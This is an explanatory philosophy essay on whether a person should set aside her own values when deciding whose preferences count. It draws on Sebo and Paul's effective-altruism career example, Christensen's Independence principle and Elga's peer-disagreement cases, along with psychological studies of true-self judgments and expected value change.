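# Setting aside your own values when deciding whose values count

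## What is the problem, and where does it come from?

Many decisions require you to decide whose preferences they should serve. You can judge people's preferences by your current values and count the ones that seem sound. Or you can set your values aside while you decide who counts, because people with different values may be as well informed and rational as you are. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2019), the philosophers Jeff Sebo and L. A. Paul pose this choice for effective altruists and find a difficulty with each option.

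Their example is a choice of career. A committed effective altruist can go to graduate school to work in research and education, go to law school to work in law and politics, or go into finance to earn a great deal of money and give it away. Graduate school and law school would be fairly continuous with college, so she has some idea of what those lives would be like. Finance is more of a gamble. She might make millions of dollars a year and donate them, but she might also fail, or succeed and stop caring about effective altruism, or go on caring but decide that she has to spend much more on herself in order to do good. She can't tell now whether that decision would reflect something she had learned or just excuse habits she had picked up from her colleagues. There is a reasonable chance that law or academia would change what she cares about too.

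Effective altruism is both a research project and a social movement. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, defines it as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and then using the findings to try to improve the world. "Good" here means wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally, though MacAskill treats that as a working hypothesis. This impartiality makes the career example awkward. Someone who only wanted to live by her own values could simply consult them. But many effective altruists, as Sebo and Paul describe them, give no special weight to what they think or feel, and they take seriously the possibility that they are wrong when equally informed people disagree with them. The future banker looks a lot like an equally informed person who disagrees.

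### Preferences, values and expected utility

A preference, in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), is a comparative evaluation that belongs to someone, as when Ann prefers tea to coffee. It differs from the judgment that tea is good, which isn't comparative, and from the claim that tea is better than coffee in some impersonal sense. Sebo and Paul do not define "value", and they use "beliefs and values" and "preferences" fairly interchangeably. Values are most naturally distinguished from preferences as the standing commitments (to reducing suffering, say, or to one's family) that underlie a person's preferences between particular options. The distinction matters little in the career example, since a change in the woman's values would show up as a change in her preferences.

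Expected utility theory is the standard account of how preferences and beliefs should combine in a choice. You list the possible outcomes of each option. You give each outcome a number for how much you value it, its utility, and multiply that number by how likely you think the outcome is if you take the option. Then you add up:

EU(option) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the option × utility of the outcome]

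Under this theory, you should choose an option with the highest total. The values in the sum are those of the person choosing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) makes explicit, so the theory is neutral about what anyone ought to care about. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she would stay committed in finance and give a fortune away, an outcome she values at 100, and a 70 percent chance that she would lose her commitment and keep the money, which she values at 10. Finance then totals 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. If she thinks law school would certainly lead to an outcome she values at 50, she should go to law school.

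But the 10 is her present opinion of the drifted banker's life. The banker might rate the same life at 80, and the formula doesn't specify which number to use.

People other than effective altruists face this problem too. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who has been offered police training and a job as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. With her current values, the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to shift to fit their jobs, and that once hers had shifted, police work would suit her very slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. She has to decide whether to choose by her current values or by those she would have as a police officer.

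### Experiences that change what you care about

Paul calls the kind of event that raises this problem a "transformative experience", meaning one that is both epistemically and personally transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative when it gives you knowledge you couldn't have got any other way, and personally transformative when it changes a core belief, value or practice. Paul (2015) illustrates the epistemic part in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* with a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room, and when she finally sees something red she learns what seeing red is like. Paul argues that having a first child puts people in Mary's position, and that for most of them it also changes what they care about.

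An experience can teach you something new without changing your values. Tasting Vegemite for the first time, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, teaches you what it tastes like but probably leaves your values as they were. Transformations can also be gradual. Sebo and Paul count moving to a new city and experiencing combat, but also the slow passage from graduate student to tenured professor. They regard all of these as in a certain sense irreversible, since even if you quit the job, you will still have had it.

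Each half creates a separate problem for the career choice. If the woman cannot know what a banker's life is like until she lives it, she may be unable to estimate its value for her accurately beforehand (Paul makes the stronger claim that this value is undefined). If the life would also change her values, her preferences before the choice (called *ex ante* in decision theory) would conflict with her preferences after it (*ex post*).

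Better evidence would reduce her ignorance. She can look at how other people have fared in finance or how she has coped with new surroundings, or she can try an internship. Sebo and Paul find a problem with each source. When they wrote, effective altruism was too young to have produced long-term studies of people who earn in order to give, and even good studies would leave her wondering whether she resembled the people in them. An internship long and intensive enough to inform her may already be changing her. Even if she could foresee exactly what she would come to want, she would still have to decide whether those wants should count now.

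### Present preferences or future ones?

Sebo and Paul compare two answers. On the ex ante privilege view, you should act only on the preferences you have at the time of choice, and treat your expected future preferences as information with no weight of their own. The woman may still ask whether her later self will have preferences that she would, on reflection, like to have, and revise her present ones accordingly. She may also treat a likely loss of commitment as a threat to her plans and guard against it. But if she rejects her expected future preferences and sees no threat in them, she should not defer to them even a little.

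According to Sebo and Paul, the view has three advantages. It coheres with standard decision theory, keeps deliberation fairly simple, and lets you act only on preferences you identify with. But it arguably conflicts with impartiality. If you expect to be at least as informed and rational in ten years as you are now, it is unclear why your present preferences should take priority merely because you have them now.

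Much of the appeal of privileging the present seems to come from cases in which the present self is the nicer one. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, shows this by reversing one of Pettigrew's examples. In the original, Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities, knowing that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Most readers will probably want him to sign. In Burri's version, Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that in retirement she will want to give to charity. If present preferences take priority simply because they are present, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to say that Fernanda's later values are morally better and deserve more weight for that reason. But ranking the two sets of values requires a standard,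 and a decision-maker will usually have to take it from what she already believes.

The other answer is the equal weight view, which says your current and expected future preferences should count equally. In the invented numbers, the woman's life as a banker whose values have drifted is worth 10 by her current preferences and 80 by her later ones, so she would value it at the average, 45. Finance then scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 45 = 61.5. If every version of her values law school at 50, finance now comes out ahead, which reverses the decision.

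Sebo and Paul think this view is arguably the more impartial of the two, since it seems arbitrary to favour your present preferences over later and equally legitimate ones. They also object that it departs from standard decision theory, complicates deliberation, and may require you to act partly on preferences from which you now feel alienated, possibly including those of a later self who doesn't care about effective altruism at all. One complication is that the average of 10 and 80 is meaningful only if both selves' utilities are measured on the same scale, and utilities come with no common scale. You can double all of one person's utilities and add one, and the new numbers will represent that person's preferences exactly as well as the old ones did; Pettigrew compares this to switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Averaging across two selves therefore requires a further assumption about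 how strong each one's feelings are.

The way an effective altruist would come to accept the equal weight view is also odd. Sebo and Paul suggest that she could do so from inside her present outlook. If the evidence indicated that she would do more good by giving weight to several conflicting perspectives, her present commitment to doing good would give her a reason to adopt that policy. But she would then be accepting the policy on the basis of her present values, and a banker who had dropped effective altruism would not find that reason persuasive.

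(They also mention, and leave alone, an ex post privilege view, on which you should act in accordance with your expected future preferences.)

### Three questions about whose preferences count

Suppose the woman gives at least some weight to preferences she does not yet have. How far should she go? Sebo and Paul divide this into three questions and describe the answers to each as "narrow" or "wide".

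Sebo and Paul begin with actual and possible preferences. Each career would give her a different set. On the narrow answer, she judges academia by the preferences she would have as an academic, law by those she would have as a lawyer, and finance by those she would have as a banker. On the wide answer, she judges each career by all three sets. The narrow answer is simpler, but it can introduce bias, because she has no reason to think that the preferences she would end up with are better informed than those she would have had on another path. Her preferences can also form a circle. Her academic self might prefer that she became a lawyer, her lawyer self that she became a banker, and her banker self that she became an academic, so she would regret any choice. Sebo and Paul say that the wide answer avoids this paradox. Whether it does depends on how she combines the three sets. If she adds up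 utilities, she gets a single ranking. If she lets the three selves vote on the careers two at a time, the majorities can form a circle too, provided that all three selves rank their own careers last or all rank them in the middle.

The next question is whether she should consider only the preferences that she would or could have, or also those that others would or could have. On the wide answer, she might have reason to consider what people in other nations and generations prefer, or would prefer, even though she could never belong to those nations or generations herself. The narrow answer is again simpler, and it fits the thought that your own preferences matter to you because they are yours. Sebo and Paul again object that it is biased and paradoxical. They allow that she may have reason to give her own future preferences extra weight, since many of her plans will need her future self's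 cooperation, but they consider this a practical reason, not a theoretical one.

Finally, having gathered all these preferences, she has to determine which of them really count. May she use her current beliefs and values to do it, or should she bracket them, that is, set them aside for this one decision without giving them up? This is the question that matters here, and from now on "the narrow approach" means using your current beliefs and values to decide whose preferences count, while "the wide approach" means deciding it without asking whether people share your current commitments. (Bracketing also has another sense, for Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose that decision-makers "bracket" those consequences of an act about which they are clueless, which is a different matter.)

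### Considering a preference and giving it weight

In their question about bracketing, Sebo and Paul distinguish the preferences to which you should "actually assign weight" from those to which you should merely consider assigning it. Giving a preference weight means letting it affect the decision. You can consider a preference without doing that, just as a hiring committee can read every application but interview only six people.

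This makes bracketing more important than its place at the end of their list suggests. The woman could give wide answers about possible selves and other people, and so include all her potential selves, the citizens of other countries, and the unborn. But if she then took the narrow approach and excluded everyone who did not share her commitment to effective altruism, only people who already agreed with her on what she cared about most would remain, and her earlier openness would have little effect on the decision.

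Groups face the same choice. Sebo and Paul argue that households, companies, movements and societies can have beliefs and values in the relevant sense, and can undergo transformations. A company that hires someone may come to want different things as a company. An effective altruist who is considering pushing to redistribute power within the movement has to ask whether the preferences the movement would have afterward should count now, and whether they must first pass a test that the present movement sets. Sebo and Paul don't assume that the right answer for a person or a household is also right for a whole society.

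On the narrow approach they describe, you might decide whose preferences count partly by asking who shares your commitment to effective altruism, though agreement need not be the only test. They argue that this simplifies deliberation by giving you a relatively clear basis for deciding who counts, but that the more you make agreement with you a condition of counting, the more you risk a biased decision.

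On the wide approach, you decide whose preferences count without considering whether they share the commitment, and you would likely give weight to a wider range of them. Sebo and Paul write that this approach "will not lead to bias", but that it complicates deliberation, because it is unclear how you can evaluate other preferences "without access to any particular standard of evaluation". They leave the matter unresolved, though they tentatively suggest that effective altruists will tend to favour the wide approach because they value impartiality.

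Sebo and Paul say that the narrow approach *can* lead to bias, which is hard to deny. They also say that the wide approach *will not*, which is a strong claim, and they give no argument for it. Someone who has put her values aside still has to choose some preferences over others, and whatever she uses to choose could also be biased. "Complicates" again seems too mild a word, because a person who really has no standard for evaluating anyone's preferences can't deliberate any further. This is the evaluation problem, and Sebo and Paul come close to stating it this strongly when they say that if you bracket all your beliefs and values, it is unclear how you can state or evaluate other people's at all.

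When Sebo and Paul describe the wide approach, they ask the woman to decide who counts without relying on one commitment, her effective altruism, but when they object to it, they imagine her without any beliefs or values. Setting aside only the values in dispute is partial bracketing, and setting aside everything is full bracketing. A woman who has bracketed only her effective altruism can still notice that a preference rests on a factual mistake or contradicts another of the same person's preferences, and she may still think that cruelty is bad. The objection is strongest against full bracketing, and it is not obvious that supporters of the wide approach have to go that far.

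## Is it biased to count only people who share your values?

Sebo and Paul don't spell out how requiring agreement would bias a decision. The likeliest reading is that someone who makes agreement a condition of counting can no longer learn from disagreement. Suppose the woman choosing a career gives weight only to people who share her commitment to effective altruism. Then:

1. If people reject effective altruism, she gives their preferences no weight.
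2. Preferences without weight cannot change her decision.
3. So nobody can change her decision by rejecting effective altruism, however many people reject it and however well informed they are.
4. So if effective altruism is a mistake, she will never learn this from anyone's disagreement.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3 alone, because she could leave a banker's preferences out of her calculation and still listen to his reasons, as a jury listens to a witness who has no vote. It follows only if she also takes his rejection of effective altruism as a sign of bad judgement. She may well do that, since bad judgement would be her obvious reason for giving him no weight. Even then, she could discover the mistake by thinking harder or learning a new fact. If agreement only earns people some extra weight, dissenters can still influence her a little. The charge is therefore most serious when people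 who disagree get no weight and she also uses agreement to judge who is worth listening to.

Epistemologists have a principle against judging people in this way, called Independence. Under it, you should not use the disputed reasoning to judge the reliability of someone who disagrees with you.

### Alicia and the drug

David Christensen, the philosopher who has done most to defend Independence, originally proposed it to rule out one way of dismissing disagreement. Someone believes a claim, meets a person who denies it, and reasons that since the claim is true, the other person must be wrong and their disagreement is no reason for doubt. Christensen pointed out in 2011 that a layman could dismiss any number of experts this way.

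Christensen, in *Formulating Independence*, illustrates the principle with a case that doesn't involve disagreement. A source that Alicia rightly trusts tells her that Karla's birthday is in May if and only if Kayla's isn't, and that either Kayla has a May birthday or the twins Layla and Lola do. Alicia correctly infers that Karla's birthday isn't in May unless Layla's is, because if Karla's is in May then Kayla's isn't, so the twins' must be. She is .99 confident in this conclusion. Then she learns that before she started, someone slipped her a drug that distorts exactly this sort of reasoning. She has taken it before and knows that 30 percent of the conclusions she feels sure of under its influence are wrong, even when her head seems perfectly clear. Christensen thinks she should lower her confidence to about .7.

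She could try to argue her way out of this. The two things she heard are true, they entail her conclusion, and her conclusion is what she came to believe, so the drug can't have affected her today. Her logic really is correct, but she still shouldn't argue like this, because she would be using a piece of reasoning to vouch for itself. Christensen suggests that she step back and treat herself as a kind of measuring device. She should ask how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone in her condition became highly confident of it:

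independent estimate = probability that P is true, given that someone relevantly like her became this confident of P, ignoring what her evidence directly implies about P

Christensen favours the view that her final confidence should equal this estimate, but he words the principle so that people who would give the estimate less influence can accept it too.

Alicia has to set aside the support that the two premises lend to her conclusion, but not everything she knows about the birthday problem. If she knew that the drug spares reasoning about people whose names begin with K or L, she could raise her estimate accordingly. Christensen's word for what she sets aside is "bracketed", and in the terms used here this is partial bracketing.

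Disagreement can have the same effect as the drug. In *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, Christensen (2018) imagines a forecaster who concludes from complex data that it will rain tomorrow, while his colleague Wendy concludes from the same data that it won't. Their records are equally good, and she has been right as often as he has in their past disagreements. Wendy is therefore his epistemic peer, meaning he thinks she is as likely as he is to be right when they disagree. He is not entitled to reason that the data support rain and so Wendy must have misread them, even if she did.

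### Two attempts to refute the principle

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, thinks Independence is plainly false. In his main example, you have just moved into 10 Maple Street. The previous tenant, Adams, never told the post office she was leaving, so her mail keeps coming. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes Adams lives there. You know that only you and your roommate do, and that your roommate isn't Adams. Obviously you should ignore Priscilla's opinion, but Independence doesn't let you use the natural reason for ignoring it, which is the same one that convinced you Adams doesn't live there.

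Lord concedes that you could reach the same verdict in a permitted way, by noting that you have more evidence than Priscilla. But he finds it bizarre that you may mention having more evidence but may not say what it is. He imagines a referee who stays quiet while you say that you know more than Priscilla, then blows a whistle when you start to say what you know.

Christensen answers this well. Once you have dismissed someone's opinion on independent grounds, you can use your original evidence again, including to explain where the other person went wrong. That is why citing it sounds so natural. He then considers a case without independent grounds, to test whether the original evidence could justify the dismissal by itself. The forecaster has no more evidence than Wendy, and it seems illegitimate for him to dismiss her by citing the data, even though the data support rain. If citing your evidence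 were enough at Maple Street, it should be enough for the forecaster too.

In Lord's other example, a philosophy professor marks a student wrong about the conclusion of an assigned passage and points to the sentences that prove it. A defender of Independence can treat this case the same way, since the professor has read far more papers than the student and knows he is better at reading them.

Moon (2016) gives a more intricate counterexample in *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement*. In Christensen's version, Boris knows that Cho is a reliable source. Cho tells him that Peggy is at the party, and that if Peggy is at the party, then Quinn is unreliable about Peggy's whereabouts. Boris then meets Quinn, who says that Peggy isn't there. He knows nothing else about Quinn. Boris infers from Cho's two statements that Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is,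 so he ignores Quinn. This seems reasonable, but his inference relies on the belief that Quinn disputes, that Peggy is at the party. Moon responds by adding exceptions to Independence.

Christensen replies that Boris doesn't need an exception, because he can reason from facts about where his belief came from. A source he knew to be reliable told him something and warned him that, if it was true, a certain stranger could not be trusted. The stranger then denied it. In situations like that, the original belief is usually right, and Boris can see this without assuming that Peggy is at the party. Christensen also worries that the exceptions would permit too much. He thinks one of them would allow a forecaster to infer from his own reading of the data that a colleague must have misread them.

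Both examples have counterparts in disputes about values. Someone who dismisses concern for chickens but has never learned how farms treat them is in Priscilla's position. You can discount her view because she lacks information, without assuming that chickens matter, so Independence lets you discount uninformed preferences. Boris's position resembles that of members of many religions and political movements, who learn a doctrine together with an explanation of why outsiders reject it, such as sin or class interest. An effective altruist may likewise have heard from her friends that she ought to give away most of her income and that people who deny this are rationalising their comforts. But Boris can rely on Cho's warning only because he already knows that Cho is reliable. The effective altruist would need a reason, independent of the outlook she shares with her friends, to trust them about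 what matters.

### From beliefs to values

The woman could make a version of Alicia's bad argument by reasoning that effective altruism is right, that the banker she might become would reject it, and that the banker's judgement must therefore have gone wrong. Anyone, including the banker, could argue this way whatever their values, so the argument can't help her find out whether she is the one who is mistaken.

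The translation assumes that her values include beliefs that could be false, such as the belief that suffering matters equally wherever it occurs. Independence is about how to assess someone's beliefs. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, her preference can't be right or wrong, so there is no reliability to estimate.

An equivalent of the .7 figure is harder to find for values. Alicia got hers from a record of similar problems with known answers, and forecasters can wait and see whether it rains. Nobody has a set of known answers about what is worth caring about. The woman can ask whether she picked up her values from friends over a few months, whether those values have survived serious criticism, and how often she has changed her mind. She can learn something about how she forms values this way, but she can't get an error rate.

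Alicia is finished once she has lowered her confidence, but the woman must also decide how much weight to give the banker's outlook. If she becomes only 70 percent sure of effective altruism, she might give his outlook 30 percent of the say, or she might act on the view she still thinks more likely. Independence doesn't settle which she should do. And if people's preferences count simply because they have them, as many would say about a friend's wish to be buried at sea, then the banker's reliability was never relevant.

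So the argument from Independence supports a weaker claim than the wide approach, namely that the woman shouldn't treat disagreement with her as proof of bad judgement. She would need a separate argument to show that she must give weight to dissenters' preferences.

Some philosophers fear that even this much leads to trouble. Vavova (2014) sets out the worry as an argument: the correct response to disagreement with a peer is agnosticism, and peers disagree a lot about morality, so we should be agnostic about a lot of morality. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Sherman assumes for the sake of argument that peers who disagree should move towards each other's views, and finds that this has counter-intuitive results in ethics. He attributes some of these results to taking seriously the possibility that moral views are mistaken, and suggests modifying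 the theory to avoid some of the more distressing ones.

People with terrible values may not be your peers, but if those values are your only evidence against them, you are relying on the reasoning in dispute. Vavova and others argue more convincingly that you have to defer to someone only if you have strong independent reason to think them reliable. This raises the evaluation problem again, because it is unclear how much independent reason you could have with your values set aside.

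### What would the bias consist in?

Moral realists think that some things matter whether or not anyone thinks so. If they are right, counting only people who share your values could be biased in the ordinary sense of tending towards error, like bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy. A woman whose values were slightly wrong would listen only to people who were wrong in the same way, and would become steadily more confident. If her values happened to be correct, the same procedure would keep them correct, but it would still be a poor procedure, just as Alicia would have been unreasonable to stay at .99 even though her logic was fine.

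On a different view, values are only attitudes, and no fact makes them correct or incorrect. The woman cares about strangers' suffering and the banker cares about his house, and neither is mistaken. The narrow approach then can't lead her away from the truth, so the objection has to be that it is arbitrary. Sebo and Paul do describe favouring your present preferences over later ones as arbitrary. Acting arbitrarily means treating two things differently without a reason that distinguishes them. The woman will say she has a reason, because one set of preferences would relieve suffering and the other wouldn't. If values are attitudes, nobody has any other kind of reason. Her critic can insist that equally legitimate values deserve equal treatment, but he would then be expressing his own attitude, which she may not share.

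One intermediate view is that the right values for you are those you would hold if you were fully informed and had thought everything through. You could then be wrong about your own values, and disagreement from a future self who has learned a great deal in finance might be good evidence that you are. A stranger's disagreement would be weaker evidence, since the stranger's reflection might lead to different values than yours would. On this view, ignoring your later selves could be a mistake even if ignoring a stranger is not.

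Sebo and Paul don't choose between these accounts. But they ask why the preferences that a narrow answer favours should be more likely to be "informed or rational", which suggests that they see bias as a tendency to get something wrong. If so, the charge of bias holds only if there is something to get wrong, though that could be as simple as the facts about what a life in finance is like.

### In defence of your present values

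The woman might deny that she is prejudiced. Prejudice means judging before considering the arguments, and she has read them and thought about them for years. Her present values are her best judgement of what matters. If she thinks that relieving suffering matters more than owning a second house, she must think that people who rank them the other way round are mistaken, and it would be strange to let them help decide anyway. On this view, excluding them is no more prejudiced than a teacher marking a pupil's answer wrong.

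Thomas Nagel considers someone in roughly this position in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, but expects that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth instead. Nagel describes two attitudes the man could take. He could be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight now. He would then think his present values are the right ones for his middle age as well. Or he could regard both sets of values as something like preferences, and accept a more general principle that people have reason to live in whatever way they choose. It would then be prudent for him to avoid doing anything that would make a respectable life impossible later.

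So the young man's answer depends on what he thinks values are. If he thinks values can be correct, he might be wrong, but he also has a reason to reject the values he will hold later. If he thinks they are more like tastes, he can't be wrong, but he can't call his later values worthless in any sense that his later self would have to accept.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who asks as a corrupted later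 self and not as her husband.

Many readers will side with the young man, as would most effective altruists. He isn't obviously biased, since he has thought about justice, reached a conclusion, and taken precautions against his own weakness. But his older self has also thought about justice, and now regards the document as the work of a naive boy who had never run an estate. If sincerely judging your own ideals to be better is enough to justify dismissing someone else's, each man can go on dismissing the other indefinitely.

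An example from Christensen suggests how one of them might do better. Two people's almanacs disagree about the population of Barcelona. If the almanacs are equally reputable, neither owner can declare the other's wrong just because it differs from his own. But suppose one of them comes from a company that pays high-school students to collect its figures from random Reddit threads. Then the owner of the reputable almanac can dismiss the other one and conclude that it is wrong about Barcelona. The young Russian may have a similar reason. He can point out, without assuming that socialism is true, that landowners have a strong interest in believing they deserve their land, and that people tend to believe what suits them.

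The woman can say something similar about the banker, who would spend all day with colleagues who see nothing wrong in keeping their money. But she has to apply the same test to herself. If her friends are effective altruists and would think less of her for leaving, she too has social reasons to keep her present values. If an honest comparison still shows that her values were formed more reliably, she can discount the banker's preferences without begging the question. She would then be excluding preferences because they were formed in an unreliable way, not because they differ from hers, and supporters of the wide approach could do the same.

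### Finding your own values in other people's true selves

It may be hard to make that comparison honestly. Christensen describes Isaac, who loathes his country's president and is sure that the president is a habitual liar. Isaac realises that his loathing may distort his judgement of the president's honesty. But if he tries to correct for this by asking how reliable he himself is, or how reliable the president's supporters are, the loathing will probably distort those answers too. Christensen thinks that Isaac should be less confident as a result, but admits that he isn't sure how to build this into Independence. People are usually invested in their values, so they are likely to have a similar problem when they assess their own reliability about them.

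Research by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, published in 2014, suggests that people's own values strongly affect which preferences they judge to be authentic, so authenticity may be a less neutral test than it appears. The woman might count only preferences that express who a person really is, and decide that the banker's preferences come from her colleagues. The young Russian did much the same when he called his ideals essential to him.

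Their first two studies had 130 and 201 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both with 803 Americans recruited online, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. Participants read about someone "different from you in almost every way" whose behaviour or thinking had changed. In the first study they read about four changes for the better, four for the worse and four neutral ones, such as a change of taste in computers. For each change, they said whether it came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" made up of what the person had learned from others, or from neither.

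On average, participants traced 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When they rated on a nine-point scale how true the person was now being to themselves, good changes averaged 6.81 and bad ones 5.23. The effect was smaller than in the original study, as measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in answers that goes with the type of change, leaving aside variation due to other factors in the analysis. It was .20 for the forced choice and .22 for the scale, compared with the .39 and .33 that Newman, Bloom and Knobe had found.

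The second study bears more directly on the narrow approach, because the participants disagreed with one another about which changes were good. Four of the changes were towards conservative values (an atheist becomes religious, for example) and four towards liberal ones (a sexist person comes to believe in equality). Participants rated how far each change was the emergence of the person's true self:

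| Participants | Average for liberal changes | Average for conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes towards their own values, by .83 and .72 standard deviations respectively. The interaction between participants' politics and the direction of the change had a partial eta squared of .35, compared with .04 in the original study, where the confidence interval extended to zero. The replication is therefore much better evidence than the original.

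The result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous and a person no longer vandalising abortion clinics, and many conservatives would approve of both. Lee and Feldman also found that participants saw somewhat more of the true self in changes that fitted social norms (correlations of .10 to .30 in the second study), so people may be responding to what is normal as well as to what they approve of. Participants also judged strangers from a short description, and were not asked about their own future selves or whose preferences should count.

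Still, two groups read the same descriptions and found different true selves in them, depending on their politics. If the woman filters preferences by asking which are authentic, she is likely to let in those she already approves of while believing the test is neutral. That is a reason to distrust the test, but it doesn't show that she is wrong to discount the preferences it excludes. Someone who thinks sexist preferences should carry no weight can reject them for being sexist and defend that as a moral judgement. The studies don't show whether that judgement would be right.

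### Expecting your values to stay as they are

People may also be too quick to assume that they have finished changing. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through the website of a popular television show, to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. Some participants then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared people's forecasts with the recollections of people ten years older. For example, an 18-year-old's forecast and a 28-year-old's recollection both cover the years from 18 to 28.

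The forecasters expected less change in their values than the older people remembered. The effect of being a forecaster (a beta coefficient of −0.46) was larger than in a similar study of personality with 7,519 adults (−0.14). The effect on values shrank with age but was still −0.34 among people aged 50 and over. Quoidbach and colleagues suspect that most people find their own values admirable and so don't like to think of them changing. They also suggest that people find it hard to imagine how they might change and conclude that they probably won't.

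If this is right, the woman should be wary of privileging her present values on the ground that she has finally settled into them, since people of every age seem to feel that way. But the study has some serious weaknesses, as Jarrett (2013) points out in *"The End of History Illusion" Illusion*. The researchers never followed anyone for ten years to see whether they changed more than they had predicted, so the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. There was a partial check for personality, but none for values. Another research project had tested the personality of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart, and the agreement between their two results was .52. In the new study, the agreement was .51 between present and remembered personality and .65 between present and predicted personality. That suggests that the memories were about right and that people predicted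 too little change, although the two projects used different questionnaires.

Jarrett's other criticism is statistical. Suppose a man rates the importance of security at 5 and thinks that in ten years it is equally likely to be 3 or 7. His best single forecast is 5, so the researchers would record that he expects no change, although he is certain that he will change by two points. In general,

|present rating − expected future rating| ≤ expected value of |present rating − future rating|

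The gap between forecasts and memories could therefore appear even if nobody had any illusions. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to address this by simply asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", and again found that people expected less change than they remembered. Jarrett thinks this doesn't entirely solve the problem, and the researchers didn't ask that question about values.

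A later study, *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, compared about 80 British participants with a larger Chinese group. Asked directly, the British participants said that their values had changed more in the past ten years (5.10 on average) than they would in the next ten (3.83). The statistical objection doesn't apply to that question, because people can say that they expect to change a lot without saying in which direction. But the asymmetry isn't universal. When the researchers calculated change from ratings of particular values, the British participants expected noticeably less change than they remembered (1.09 versus 1.61), while the Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered (1.10 versus 1.18).

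It may not always be an illusion, either. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 reported that they had become more open and extraverted over the past decade but expected no further change in these traits. This roughly matches how a meta-analysis had found the traits develop, so the participants may just have had a fair idea of how people usually age. It is unclear whether the same is true of values.

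A woman who underestimates how much she will change may never ask whether her later values should count. Research like this could correct her estimate, but it couldn't settle that question. Parfit's Russian, who doesn't suffer from the illusion, signs the document because he sees that his ideals may fade.

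## If you set your values aside, what can you still judge with?

Suppose the woman choosing a career brackets everything she believes and values before she decides whose preferences count. She then faces the evaluation problem, which goes like this:

1. She must either count some preferences for more than others or count them all alike.
2. To do either for a reason, she needs a standard for which differences between preferences matter.
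3. She can use a standard only if she accepts it, and accepting a standard means believing or valuing something.
4. She has bracketed everything she believes or values.
5. So she has no standard, and whatever she decides will be arbitrary.

Even counting everyone alike requires judgement. She would have to decide whether "everyone" includes the dead, or people who will exist only if she goes into finance, and whether a mild wish should count as much as a desperate one. Drawing lots also requires judgement, because she has to choose whom to include in the draw.

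She may not even be able to state other people's values, as Sebo and Paul suspect. To say that a banker wants a second house, she must interpret what he says and does, which requires beliefs about houses, money and how people behave when they want something.

### One commitment or all of them?

Partial bracketing seems to avoid both difficulties, because the fourth step is true only if you bracket all your values, and Sebo and Paul's example of bias concerns a single commitment. If the woman bracketed only her commitment to effective altruism, she would no longer be rewarding people for agreeing with her about it, and she could still judge with the rest of her values.

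That depends on whether you can remove one commitment from your outlook without disturbing the others. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines that you know Jennifer Lopez partly from meeting her and partly from the tabloids. You can set the tabloids aside and still say what you think of her, because they have influenced your opinion by a fairly separate route. But you can't do the same with your beliefs that humans have bodies and that the Earth exists. There is no answer to how confident you would be, without those beliefs, that she once dated Ben Affleck, because too much of your thinking depends on them.

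Effective altruism is probably harder to set aside than the tabloids but easier than the existence of the Earth. If the woman took it up last year after reading a book, she can remember roughly how she judged people before. If it has since changed what she thinks about animals, money and her family, it will be much harder to set aside.

### Elga's abortion case

Elga is interested in how far to trust someone who disagrees with you. His rule is roughly this:

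your confidence that you are right = how likely you would think it that you'd be right if the two of you disagreed in these circumstances, leaving aside your reasoning about the disputed claim

The rule is easy to apply when you and a friend get different answers to 5,243,324 × 922, because you judge her arithmetic by her training and record, neither of which depends on the answer to this problem.

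Abortion is a harder case. Elga describes Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions wrong. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it too. She therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer on the question and needn't give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

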